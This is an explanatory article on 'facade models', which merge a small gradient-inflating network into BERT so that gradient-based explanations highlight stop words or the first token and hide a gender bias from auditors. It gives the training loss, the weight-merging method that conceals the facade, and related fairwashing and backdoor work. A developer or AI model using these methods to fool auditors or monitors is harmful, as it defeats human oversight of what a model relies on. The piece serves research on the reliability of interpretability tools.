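# Facade models: how gradient-based explanations of language classifiers can be manipulated

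## How gradients are used to explain a text classifier

A gradient-based explanation uses calculus to estimate which words in a text led a neural network to its prediction. Developers and auditors use such explanations to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence or on something it should ignore, such as a person's gender. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can make these explanations point to irrelevant words by merging the classifier with a small second network, the facade model, which adds large, misleading gradients but barely changes the predictions.

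The first example is a line from a film review, "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis". A sentiment classifier labels it positive both before and after being merged with a facade model. Before the merge, a tool that looks for influential words by swapping them replaces "solid" and "examination". Afterwards, it also replaces "a", "of" and "the", and a heatmap of the sentence highlights stop words, the very common words that are little help in judging whether a reviewer liked a film. Someone reading this heatmap would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use meaning.

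### From text to gradient

The main experiments use BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained on books and Wikipedia so that others could finetune it for particular tasks. BERT cuts a text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000; "midlife" becomes "mid" and "life". Each token enters the network as an embedding, which is a vector of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the size Wang and colleagues used. Twelve layers then mix information between the tokens. A last layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit, from the vector at a special token that BERT puts in front of every text.

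The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of a chosen label, here about 0.13 for "positive", and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. During training, the chosen label is the correct answer. An analyst wants to explain the network's actual prediction, even if it is wrong, so *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) uses that prediction as the label.

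Training adjusts the classifier's weights to fit the texts, while a gradient-based explanation keeps the weights fixed and measures how fast the loss would change if each token's embedding moved slightly. The result for one token is its input gradient, a vector with as many entries as the embedding. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the input gradients of all the tokens.

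A heatmap needs a single number per token, though, and not 768. Wang and colleagues take the dot product of gradient and embedding, drop the sign, and divide by the total for the whole text:

aᵢ = |∇ᵢL · xᵢ| / Σⱼ |∇ⱼL · xⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, L is the loss, ∇ᵢL is the gradient of the loss with respect to xᵢ, and aᵢ is the token's attribution, its share of the importance.

The dot product gives a quick estimate of the effect of blanking out a token. Replacing the token's embedding with zeros moves it by −xᵢ, which, to a first-order approximation, changes the loss by about −∇ᵢL · xᵢ. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) starts with a slower, more direct method, which is to delete a word, run the model again, and record how far its confidence in the original prediction falls. This takes a separate run for every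 word. In the paper's experiments, the gradient approximation picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive search did.

Take an invented input of two tokens, "solid film", with embeddings of only two numbers each.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Dot product | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | (2, 1) | (−0.3, −0.2) | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| film | (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Blanking "solid" would raise the loss by about 0.8 and make the prediction less certain, while blanking "film" would lower the loss by about 0.2. The attributions don't show this difference in direction. Each attribution also depends on the others. If the dot product for "film" grew from 0.2 to 7.2, the attribution of "solid" would drop from 0.8 to 0.1, even though "solid" and its gradient had not changed.

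This formula is a convention. Wallace and colleagues instead leave out the embedding and score each token by the length of its gradient vector, which would give shares of about 0.72 and 0.28 in this example.

### The five tools

Wang and colleagues tested the five tools in AllenNLP Interpret, an open-source toolkit that all four researchers had helped to write. Three of the tools produce saliency maps, which show the text with each token shaded according to its attribution.

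The plain gradient map shades tokens by the formula above. The idea comes from image recognition, where Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, differentiated a class's score with respect to every pixel. Analysts read the darkest tokens as the ones the prediction is most sensitive to. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, BERT fills the blank in "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient", giving "nurse" a probability of 47.1 per cent and "doctor" 10.0 per cent. The map highlights "emergency" and "her", which suggests that BERT is using gender to predict the profession.

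A gradient describes the network at only one point. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that it can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the input with random noise added, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the results. For text, it adds the noise to the embeddings. The analyst reads the map as before and can be somewhat more confident that a dark token doesn't depend on the gradient at a single point, although all the noisy copies still lie close to the original input.

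Integrated Gradients covers a longer distance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to repair a specific fault. Imagine an output that rises in step with x until x reaches 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain method gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x′, an input that carries no information, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

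IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, i now runs over the individual numbers in the input, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. For networks in general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. An analyst can therefore treat the map as an account of where the whole score came from, which a local sensitivity cannot provide.

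For text, the baseline is a zero embedding for every token. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using 20 to 300 points. Wang and colleagues used 10, but report that changing the number had little effect on their results.

The remaining two tools edit the text. Input reduction deletes the token with the lowest attribution, recomputes the attributions, and repeats this while the prediction stays the same. A variant, beam search, tries several low-ranked tokens at each step and so ends with fewer tokens. The tokens that remain should be enough for the prediction. In one example from the toolkit, the words "in downtown" are enough for a model to tag a phrase as a location.

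The words left after input reduction often make no sense. Feng and colleagues, who introduced the method, had a model that correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When they reduced the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. They attributed this to neural networks being overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. Because ordinary models also produce nonsensical remainders, finding one is evidence of odd behaviour but not of tampering.

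*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack on classifiers that process text character by character, using the gradient to choose which character to change. Swapping one token for another changes the embedding from the old vector to the new one, and the dot product of that change with the gradient estimates the change in the loss. A single gradient computation can therefore rank every possible swap without running the model on each. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to P moved the classification of a news story from "World" at 57 per cent to "Sci/Tech" at 95 per cent.

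AllenNLP Interpret applies the same idea to whole words. Replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" in a review that ends "I would recommend it to anyone!" flips the prediction from positive to negative. Wang and colleagues' version starts by replacing the token with the largest gradient and keeps replacing tokens until the prediction changes. The analyst can then see which tokens the prediction seems to depend on and judge from the number of replacements how well the gradient identified them.

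### Why analysts trusted gradients

Wang and colleagues list three reasons why gradients were considered faithful in 2020. First, gradients depend on all of a network's parameters, so they take into account every component that affects the output. Second, they are exact for a linear model. If the score is w · x + b, the gradient is w, and each product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i contributes to the score. Third, close to any input, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues had used this last argument to justify the first saliency maps.

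For a deep network, the case for gradient explanations rests mostly on the local approximation, which supports weaker conclusions than a heatmap suggests. The approximation holds for small changes to the embeddings, but deleting a word is a large change. Feng and colleagues warned that heatmaps encourage people to see a weighted sum of words when the network may be doing something quite different, and they showed a heatmap that changed drastically after its least important word was deleted. None of the three reasons for trusting gradients rules out a developer training a network to have misleading ones, because those gradients would still be mathematically correct, depend on every parameter, and describe the network accurately in the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

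Gradients also looked good compared with the main alternative, attention weights. These are the proportions in which a network such as BERT combines information from different tokens, and analysts often present them as showing what the model focuses on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers with a penalty for placing attention on chosen words such as "she" or "Mr". One task was to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data skewed so that gender helped. The penalised classifier was still about 96 per cent accurate, against roughly 93 per cent for one without access to the gender words, so it was evidently still using them. Three readers who saw the ordinary attention display judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions, compared with zero for the manipulated display.

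Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that attention is only one of several routes by which a token can influence the output. A network can lower a token's attention weight while the token's information reaches the output by another route. A gradient accounts for every route, so it seemed much harder to fake. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers had even used gradients as the standard for judging whether other explanations were faithful.

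### The developer as adversary

In the facade paper's threat model, the adversary is the person or organisation that built the classifier. Suppose a company's classifier relies on gender and a regulator wants to see how it reaches its decisions. The company controls every weight. The regulator receives the finished network, feeds it texts, and runs standard tools on the gradients. The company wants to keep the predictions the same and change only what those tools display. Because the manipulation is in the weights, the company does not need to know in advance which texts the regulator will try.

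In an ordinary adversarial example, such as the news story with the altered letter, the attacker leaves the model alone and changes the input to try to cause a wrong prediction. Some researchers have also changed inputs to alter the explanation but not the prediction, which is close to what Wang and colleagues wanted to achieve. But they consider input changes unrealistic when a regulator is auditing a particular decision, because the regulator already has the text. Manipulating the model suits that situation better because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

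People still use gradients to inspect models from suppliers they have reason to distrust. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025), a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a defence against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by whoever trained the model, that forces a chosen label whenever a trigger such as the rare string "cf" appears. The defence scores each token by multiplying the attention it receives by the size of its gradient, each taken relative to the average for the text. If the highest score in a text passes a threshold set on clean data, the defence garbles the suspicious token by inserting or replacing a character or two and runs the classifier again.

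On BERT, this defence cut the success rate of three backdoor attacks to zero on all three datasets. It did worst on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, where one attack still worked 20 per cent of the time. But both parts of the score come from a network whose weights the suspected attacker supplied. The attacks tested plant triggers but don't disguise the gradients, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against a supplier who did both.

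## How the facade model is built and why it works

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Wang and colleagues use this rule to separate a classifier's predictions from its gradients. They keep the original model, train a second network g, the facade model, and add the outputs of the two:

f̃(y|x) = f_orig(y|x) + g(y|x)

Here f̃ is the merged model, x is the text's embeddings, and y is a class. If the facade model g gives every class nearly the same score, the original model still determines the prediction. If g also has much larger gradients than the original model, most of the merged model's gradient comes from g.

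### Training the facade

The facade learns by minimising this loss:

−λ_g Σ_{j∈A} aⱼ − H(g(y|x))

A is the set of positions in the text that the developer wants the tools to highlight, and aⱼ is the attribution of the token at position j. H is the entropy of the facade's predicted probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. For two classes, H is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the two are equally likely. Because of the minus signs, lowering the loss means raising the attribution of the chosen tokens and spreading the predicted probabilities more evenly.

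The weight λ_g sets the balance between these aims, and Wang and colleagues use 1,000. The attributions in a text add up to 1, so moving 0.1 per cent of the total to the chosen tokens lowers the loss by 1, which is more than the entropy of a two-class prediction can contribute. The entropy term was still effective, since the first-token facade for film reviews was right 48.5 per cent of the time on its own, which is close to chance.

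Attributions are shares, however, so this loss doesn't depend on the absolute size of the gradients. Multiplying all of them by ten would leave every aⱼ the same. In experiments, the facade's gradients were large enough to dominate BERT's, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

Training the facade also requires second derivatives. Each attribution already contains a gradient, and training has to compute how that gradient changes with each of the facade's weights. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, or N² entries for N weights. Wang and colleagues need only the entries that pair a weight with one of the D numbers in a chosen token's embedding, which is |A| × D × N entries for |A| chosen tokens. Each of the facade's embeddings has 256 numbers, so a 30,000-token vocabulary alone accounts for about 7.7 million weights. With one chosen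 token, the full Hessian would be at least 30,000 times larger than the part they need.

Training a facade took one pass through the data and less than two hours. Wang and colleagues saved several versions during training and kept the one with the highest average attribution on the chosen tokens in held-out texts. In the notes to their code, they advise others to choose a version by hand in the same way.

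There are two kinds of facade model. One highlights the first token after the special token that opens every BERT input. The other highlights all stop words, using the list in NLTK, a widely used language-processing library. The first-token facade can find its target by position alone, but the stop-word facade has to recognise particular words wherever they occur. For example, in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the input might be "two men are shouting" and "two men are quiet". The first-token facade should highlight the opening "two", and the stop-word facade should highlight both occurrences of "are".

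### Joining the two networks

Wang and colleagues combine the weights of the two networks into a single Transformer, the type of network BERT is, where they run side by side. Adding up the outputs of two separate networks would also mislead the explanation tools, but the facade would be easy to see.

The merge starts with the embeddings. For each token, the merged model places the original embedding and the facade's embedding end to end, so that 768 numbers from BERT-base and 256 from the facade form one vector of 1,024. The linear layers, which multiply such vectors by a matrix of weights, get a block-diagonal matrix:

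| | Original part of the vector | Facade part of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| **Original part of the result** | W_orig | 0 |
| **Facade part of the result** | 0 | W_g |

Multiplying this matrix by the joined vector (h_orig, h_g) gives (W_orig h_orig, W_g h_g), which is what the two networks would have computed separately. The zeros keep each part from affecting the other. The bias vectors, which a layer adds after multiplying, are also joined end to end.

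Layer normalisation rescales a vector using the mean and spread of its entries, so applying it to all 1,024 entries at once would mix the two networks. The merged model therefore normalises the 768 original entries and the 256 facade entries separately. Attention is the easiest part to merge, because a Transformer layer already runs several attention heads in parallel and the facade's heads can run alongside them.

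BERT-large, the bigger published version of BERT, also has a width of 1,024, and Wang and colleagues report that they could load and run the merged model with BERT-large's code. The merged model still differs from BERT-large, which has 24 layers to BERT-base's 12 and usually normalises all 1,024 entries together. They briefly discuss how a developer might hide the merger, but leave a deeper study of concealment to others.

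Wang and colleagues write on their project page that the two networks "only sum at the output layer". The paper is less clear about whether they add probabilities or logits. The notation f(y|x) usually stands for a probability, but in a caption they attribute the unchanged predictions to the original model dominating the logits. They most likely add the logits, since the last linear layer of a BERT classifier produces logits.

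Adding the two models' logits, rather than averaging their probabilities, preserves the original model's confidence when the facade's logits are equal. In the earlier example, logits of 2 and 0 gave "positive" a probability of 0.88. If the facade adds 0.3 to both, the probability stays at 0.88, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Averaging the original probabilities with the facade's even split would lower it to 0.69, though "positive" would still be ahead.

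The facade doesn't have to do all the work. Its share of the merged gradient also grows if the original model's gradients shrink, so Wang and colleagues tested a variant in which they first finetune the original model with a different loss:

λ_rp L + Σⱼ |∇ⱼL · xⱼ|

L is the ordinary task loss, which keeps the classifier accurate, and λ_rp is 3. The sum is the total that the attribution formula divides by. Lowering it makes the gradients smaller in absolute terms, which the facade's own loss cannot do. One pass through the data produces the regularised original model. The disadvantage for the developer is that this step changes the network whose predictions the merge was supposed to preserve.

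### Retraining one network instead

Earlier manipulations used a single network. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) finetuned three image classifiers with a loss that added a penalty on their heatmaps to the usual classification error. One penalty made the heatmaps highlight the edge of the picture regardless of its content. Another swapped the explanations for an elephant and a fire engine in images that contained both. The swap worked for about 95 per cent of test images in the best case and for none in the worst. Across the manipulations, top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

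Retraining might have changed what the network relied on, which would make the new heatmaps accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this for one network by altering pixels in order of importance, as ranked by the old heatmaps and by the new ones. The retrained network reacted almost exactly as the original had when they used the old ranking. It reacted less to the new ranking than to random alterations, so the new heatmaps were wrong. There is less doubt about a facade because the merged model still contains the original network, unless the developer has regularised that network first.

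Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, retrained classifiers for tabular data, such as credit records, with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to one sensitive feature, such as gender or age. In one dataset, a tool that multiplies gradient by input ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before retraining and about three afterward. The new models still seemed to use the sensitive feature, since they were more accurate than models trained with that feature held constant.

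But the predictions changed noticeably. Across four datasets, average accuracy on new cases fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the retrained models disagreed with the originals on 7 to 19 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues' merged models disagreed with the originals on 1 per cent of film reviews and 2 per cent of inference examples, but the tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

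Wang and colleagues also tried retraining a single language model, which noticeably reduced its accuracy. They call these experiments preliminary and give no figures, so there is little evidence that language models need a separate facade. Accuracy may have dropped because a single network has to use the same weights to classify texts and to produce false gradients, whereas a merged model has separate weights for each.

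### Why predictions don't determine gradients

Both approaches work because a function's slope can change a lot while its height barely changes. Fine ripples on a flat sheet of metal, for example, hardly affect its height but make it steep almost everywhere. Ordinary networks can show a similar effect. Many contain ReLUs, units that make the output a patchwork of linear pieces. When an input moves from one piece to the next, the output changes only slightly but the gradient jumps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this to explain how attackers can alter an explanation by making tiny changes to the input.

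A developer who controls the weights can create the ripples on purpose. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, illustrate this with the function ε sin(mx). Its value stays between −ε and ε, but its slope reaches ε × m, so increasing m makes it steeper without making it higher. With ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000, the slope reaches 10.

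Srinivas and Fleuret add this wave to the loss. A merged model can add it only through the logits, but the effect is much the same. In an invented example, a text has two tokens, each with a one-number embedding, x₁ or x₂. Each network's margin is its logit for "positive" minus its logit for "negative". The original model's margin is 3x₂, so token 1 has no effect on it. The facade's margin is 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − 1)). The input is (1, 1).

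| Network | Margin | Slope for token 1 | Slope for token 2 | Attribution of token 1 | Attribution of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Facade | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Merged | 3 | 10 | 3 | 77% | 23% |

Both embeddings are 1, so multiplying by them leaves the slopes unchanged, and 10 out of 13 is 77 per cent. The attribution formula uses the gradient of the loss rather than the margin, but with two classes these gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every token. That factor cancels when the formula turns the products into shares.

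The merge leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.95. For other inputs the facade shifts the margin by at most 0.01, so it can change a prediction only where the original model's margin was within 0.01 of zero. But the saliency map now shows token 1, which the original model ignores, as more than three times as important as the token that model uses. If regularisation had first reduced the original slope from 3 to 1 without changing the margin, token 1's share of the saliency would be 91 per cent.

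The gradient in this example describes the model only very close to the input. The slope for token 1 halves when x₁ moves by about a thousandth. Going by the gradient, blanking the token by setting x₁ to 0 should lower the margin by 10, but the margin actually falls by about 0.008.

The sine wave proves only that such functions exist. Wang and colleagues don't analyse the shape of their trained facades between one text and another.

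Srinivas and Fleuret's main result is a different one, and it can't explain the facade. They show that adding the same function q(x) to every logit can change the gradients of the logits in any way at all without changing a single probability. This would mislead anyone who differentiates a logit, as Simonyan and colleagues did for the first saliency maps. The gradient of the loss for class i, however, is

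−∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

where fⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ its probability. Adding q to every logit adds −∇q + Σⱼ pⱼ∇q, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

Wang and colleagues' tools use the gradient of the loss, so a facade whose predictions were perfectly uniform for every input would have no effect on them. The facade's logits can be almost equal at a real text, but their slopes there must differ. The sine facade meets this condition because its margin is 0 and its slope is 10 at the same point.

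### Inputs that never occur

The sine facade slightly changes the output for most inputs. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that a manipulated classifier can avoid even this small change if it has to match the original only on data that could really occur.

Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most grids of random pixels, for instance, look nothing like a photograph. Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, where d is much smaller than D. They prove that for any classifier with bounded gradients and any explanation a developer wants it to have, there is a second classifier with exactly the same outputs everywhere on the surface and an explanation close to the desired one. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between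 the second classifier's explanation and the desired one is at most d/D.

For a function defined throughout a room, knowing its values on a sheet of paper in that room determines its slope along the sheet, but not in directions that leave it. Similarly, when d is much smaller than D, most directions leave the surface, and the developer can choose the slopes in all of them.

The paper's loan example uses a linear score. A bank scores applicants by gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and by income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of this score is the two weights, so it reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The table shows the result for a man whose income, on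 the bank's scale, is 1.

| Feature | Value | Old weight | Old contribution | New weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −400 |
| Score | | | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

Under the attribution formula, gender's share falls from 90 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Because the score is linear, its gradients are exact, and a change in income alone would move the new score about 445 times as much as an equal change in gender. But no applicant's income can change while their taxes stay the same, so the explanation mainly describes applicants who cannot exist.

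For neural networks, Anders and colleagues approximated the second classifier by training it. They trained image classifiers to produce heatmaps in the shape of the number 42, which changed accuracy by about 0.2 per cent. The heatmaps of a single manipulated network showed the 42 whether they were computed with the plain gradient, gradient times input, or Integrated Gradients.

They left language for future work, but the argument seems to apply even more strongly there. One photograph can change gradually into another, but no token lies between "good" and "great". Gradient methods work in a continuous space, which, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes, makes them hard to apply directly to language models. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, real texts use only 30,000 separate points in BERT's 768-dimensional embedding space.

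For text, the surface is just a set of isolated points. Predictions at isolated points don't determine a slope in any direction, so d is 0, and so is the theorem's error bound, d/D. Two classifiers could in principle agree on every possible text and still have completely different gradients at each one. This doesn't show that a developer can train such a network in practice.

Predictions constrain gradients so little that it is puzzling why the gradients of ordinary networks are informative at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also contain an implicit model of what the inputs in each class look like, and that gradients are informative when this model resembles the real data. To test this, they trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that either strengthened or weakened the resemblance. They then replaced the pixels ranked least important by gradient and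 measured how much accuracy dropped.

When Srinivas and Fleuret strengthened the resemblance, the network's accuracy on altered images fell less than an ordinary network's, and when they weakened it, accuracy fell more. But strengthening it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 78 to 72 per cent. They couldn't explain why ordinary training produces the resemblance.

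## What happened to each analysis tool

How much a facade misleads an analyst depends on the size of its gradients relative to the original model's. Wang and colleagues measured this for BERT-base on four datasets. SST-2 contains film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. SNLI is an inference dataset in which each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. In Biosbias, the model predicts a person's profession from their biography. The first-token facade targets the first word of the premise in SNLI and of the question in SQuAD.

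### The predictions

On three of the four datasets, merging hardly changed accuracy. The original model was right on 92.7 per cent of SST-2 sentences, compared with 92.8 per cent after merging with the first-token facade and 92.2 per cent with the stop-word facade. On SNLI the figures were 90.7, 90.5 and 90.4 per cent. Predictions stayed the same for 99 per cent of SST-2 sentences and 98 per cent of SNLI examples.

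SQuAD was the exception. The stop-word facade lowered the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer from 77.0% to 73.4%, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 85.2 to 83.3. The first-token facade changed neither score.

### The saliency maps

P@1 is the percentage of inputs whose highest-attribution token is one the facade was trained to highlight. The table gives the P@1 values Wang and colleagues report before and after the merge.

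| Facade target | Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| First token | Inference | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| First token | Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| First token | Biographies | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
| Stop words | Sentiment | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
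| Stop words | Inference | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Stop words | Question answering | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
| Stop words | Biographies | 2.9 → 87.9 | 1.9 → 78.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

The plain gradient map was the easiest to manipulate, since the facade's training loss contains the same attribution formula. SmoothGrad is a better test of whether the manipulation carries over to other tools, and it was almost as easy to manipulate. P@1 doesn't measure how far the top token leads the others, so Wang and colleagues also report the average attribution of the targeted tokens. For film reviews, the first token's average share rose from 6.2 to 67.8 per cent under the plain gradient and from 6.0 to 58.9 per cent under SmoothGrad, but only from 3.8 to 4.2 per cent under Integrated Gradients.

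Integrated Gradients did much worse when the developer had regularised the original model first. On film reviews, P@1 for the first token was 47.8 and the token's average share was 29.8 per cent. The regularised stop-word version gave a similar P@1 of 46.7. Accuracy stayed at 92.4 and 92.7 per cent, so the developer lost very little accuracy. On SNLI, regularisation raised P@1 to only 5.6 and 6.2. Wang and colleagues report no regularised results for the other two datasets.

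Question answering was harder to manipulate. Under the plain gradient, the first token of the question had the highest attribution in 49.0 per cent of cases, but its average share of the attribution was only 11.4 per cent. The facade had learned its task, since on its own it gave that token 94.8 per cent, but its gradients were evidently too small next to the original model's. If the merged attribution were a weighted average of the two models' attributions, the facade would account for about a ninth of the total in question answering and two thirds in sentiment analysis. This estimate is rough because gradients of opposite sign partly cancel, but it fits a training loss that rewards attribution shares regardless of the gradients' absolute size.

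The method also worked on an LSTM, an older type of network than BERT that reads a text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with an LSTM classifier merged with an LSTM facade. Under the plain gradient, P@1 rose from 2.1 to 81.2 for the first token and from 0.9 to 71.2 for stop words. Under Integrated Gradients, the first token ranked first slightly less often than before, but its average share rose from 5.2 to 18.1 per cent.

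### Deleting and replacing words

A facade that inflates the attribution of stop words should protect them from deletion during input reduction, so Wang and colleagues counted the stop words left after reduction. They deleted words only from the premise in SNLI and only from the question in SQuAD, and the facade in these experiments targeted the same parts.

| Task | Stop words among the remaining tokens (%) | Reductions that left only stop words (%) |
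|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21.7 → 61.5 | 4.8 → 28.3 |
| Inference | 16.0 → 63.1 | 2.7 → 33.9 |
| Question answering | 24.2 → 28.1 | 0.1 → 0.0 |

A beam search that tried three candidates at each step reduced almost half of the film reviews to only stop words, compared with 12.8 per cent for the original model. The question-answering results again changed little.

The merged model really does make the same prediction from "of the" as from the whole sentence, so these remainders aren't false in the way that a manipulated heatmap is. The original model would nearly always also make the same prediction from both, because the merged model's predictions come from it. The mistake is to infer that "of" and "the" drove the prediction when the other words were present. Even ordinary networks have many nonsensical remainders that are enough to produce the same prediction, and the facade changes which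 one the tool finds.

For HotFlip, Wang and colleagues counted the replacements needed to change a prediction. With the first-token facade, the tool usually wasted its first replacement on the first token before replacing words that affected the prediction. As a result, 31.7 per cent of film reviews changed label after one replacement in the original model, while a similar share, 31.4 per cent, needed two in the merged model.

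The stop-word facade impaired HotFlip more because a sentence contains many stop words, and HotFlip tried replacing those before it reached the important words. Wang and colleagues call the tool "nearly useless" for analysing this model. They show the increase in replacements as a histogram, which leaves out texts that needed more than 16. They give averages only for the regularised version, which needed 6.6 replacements for sentiment and 5.5 for inference.

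The natural language inference result is weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 random SNLI examples and write that they replaced only stop words in the premise. Under that rule, HotFlip has to choose stop words whichever model it is analysing, so the experiment can't show that the facade diverted it from more important words.

### Hiding a gender bias

The Biosbias experiment most closely resembles a company with something to hide. Wang and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish surgeons from physicians using their biographies. To make gender a useful shortcut, they kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians. This left 5,634 biographies for training and 313 for validation. Pruthi and colleagues had used the same set-up in their attention experiments.

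For the merge, they reused the stop-word facade from sentiment analysis. A developer could in this way train one facade and attach it to classifiers for different tasks. Accuracy went from 95.85 to 95.53 per cent, which is a difference of one biography in 313. (An appendix also lists settings for training a facade on Biosbias itself, so some of the Biosbias figures in the saliency table may come from a dedicated facade.)

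The measure of bias was the average attribution of a gender pronoun such as "he" or "her". The percentages in brackets compare this with the attribution of the average token.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.017 (+15%) | 0.017 (+17%) | 0.021 (+43%) |
| Merged | 0.006 (−56%) | 0.007 (−51%) | 0.023 (+54%) |

Under the plain gradient, pronouns went from slightly more important than the average token to less than half as important. An auditor using either of the first two tools would conclude that the classifier pays little attention to gender. Integrated Gradients gave pronouns a little more weight after the merge than before.

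Even before the facade was added, the plain gradient detected this bias only weakly. It gave pronouns only 15 per cent more attribution than the average token, although Wang and colleagues had deliberately skewed the data. The drop is also slightly odd, because the facade was trained to highlight stop words and NLTK's list of them includes pronouns such as "he" and "her". However, the training loss depends only on the total attribution of all stop words, so the facade can reduce the loss by highlighting other stop words instead.

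### Why Integrated Gradients held up

Wang and colleagues explain the resistance of Integrated Gradients by its implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input always get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. They argue that the merged model and the original are nearly the same function, so Integrated Gradients gives them nearly the same attributions.

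Implementation invariance can't be the whole explanation, because plain gradients have it too. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the term, note that a gradient depends only on the function, not on how a network computes it. They used the property to criticise other methods, which replace gradients with larger, discrete steps. Implementation invariance also applies only when two models' outputs are exactly equal at every point in the embedding space, so it guarantees nothing about models that are only nearly equal, such as the original and merged models.

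Completeness, the rule that Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the change in output from baseline to input, explains the difference better. The method is also linear, as Sundararajan and colleagues show, which means that the attributions for a sum of two networks are the sums of their separate attributions. A merged model's attributions are therefore the original's plus the facade's, and the facade's must add up to the change in the facade's own output. If that output is nearly even at both ends of the path, the facade has almost nothing to distribute. The plain gradient is under no such restriction. (Wang and colleagues differentiate the loss, which is not exactly the sum of two networks' losses, so for their maps this holds only approximately.)

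The results for the facade on its own support this account. Integrated Gradients gave the first token 98.2 per cent of the attribution when applied to the sentiment facade alone, but 4.2 per cent when applied to the merged model. So the facade misdirects Integrated Gradients as well, but its contribution is too small to matter once the original model's is added. This account assumes that the facade's predictions are also even at the zero baseline. That remains untested, because training pushes the facade towards even predictions on real texts and the paper doesn't report its output at the baseline.

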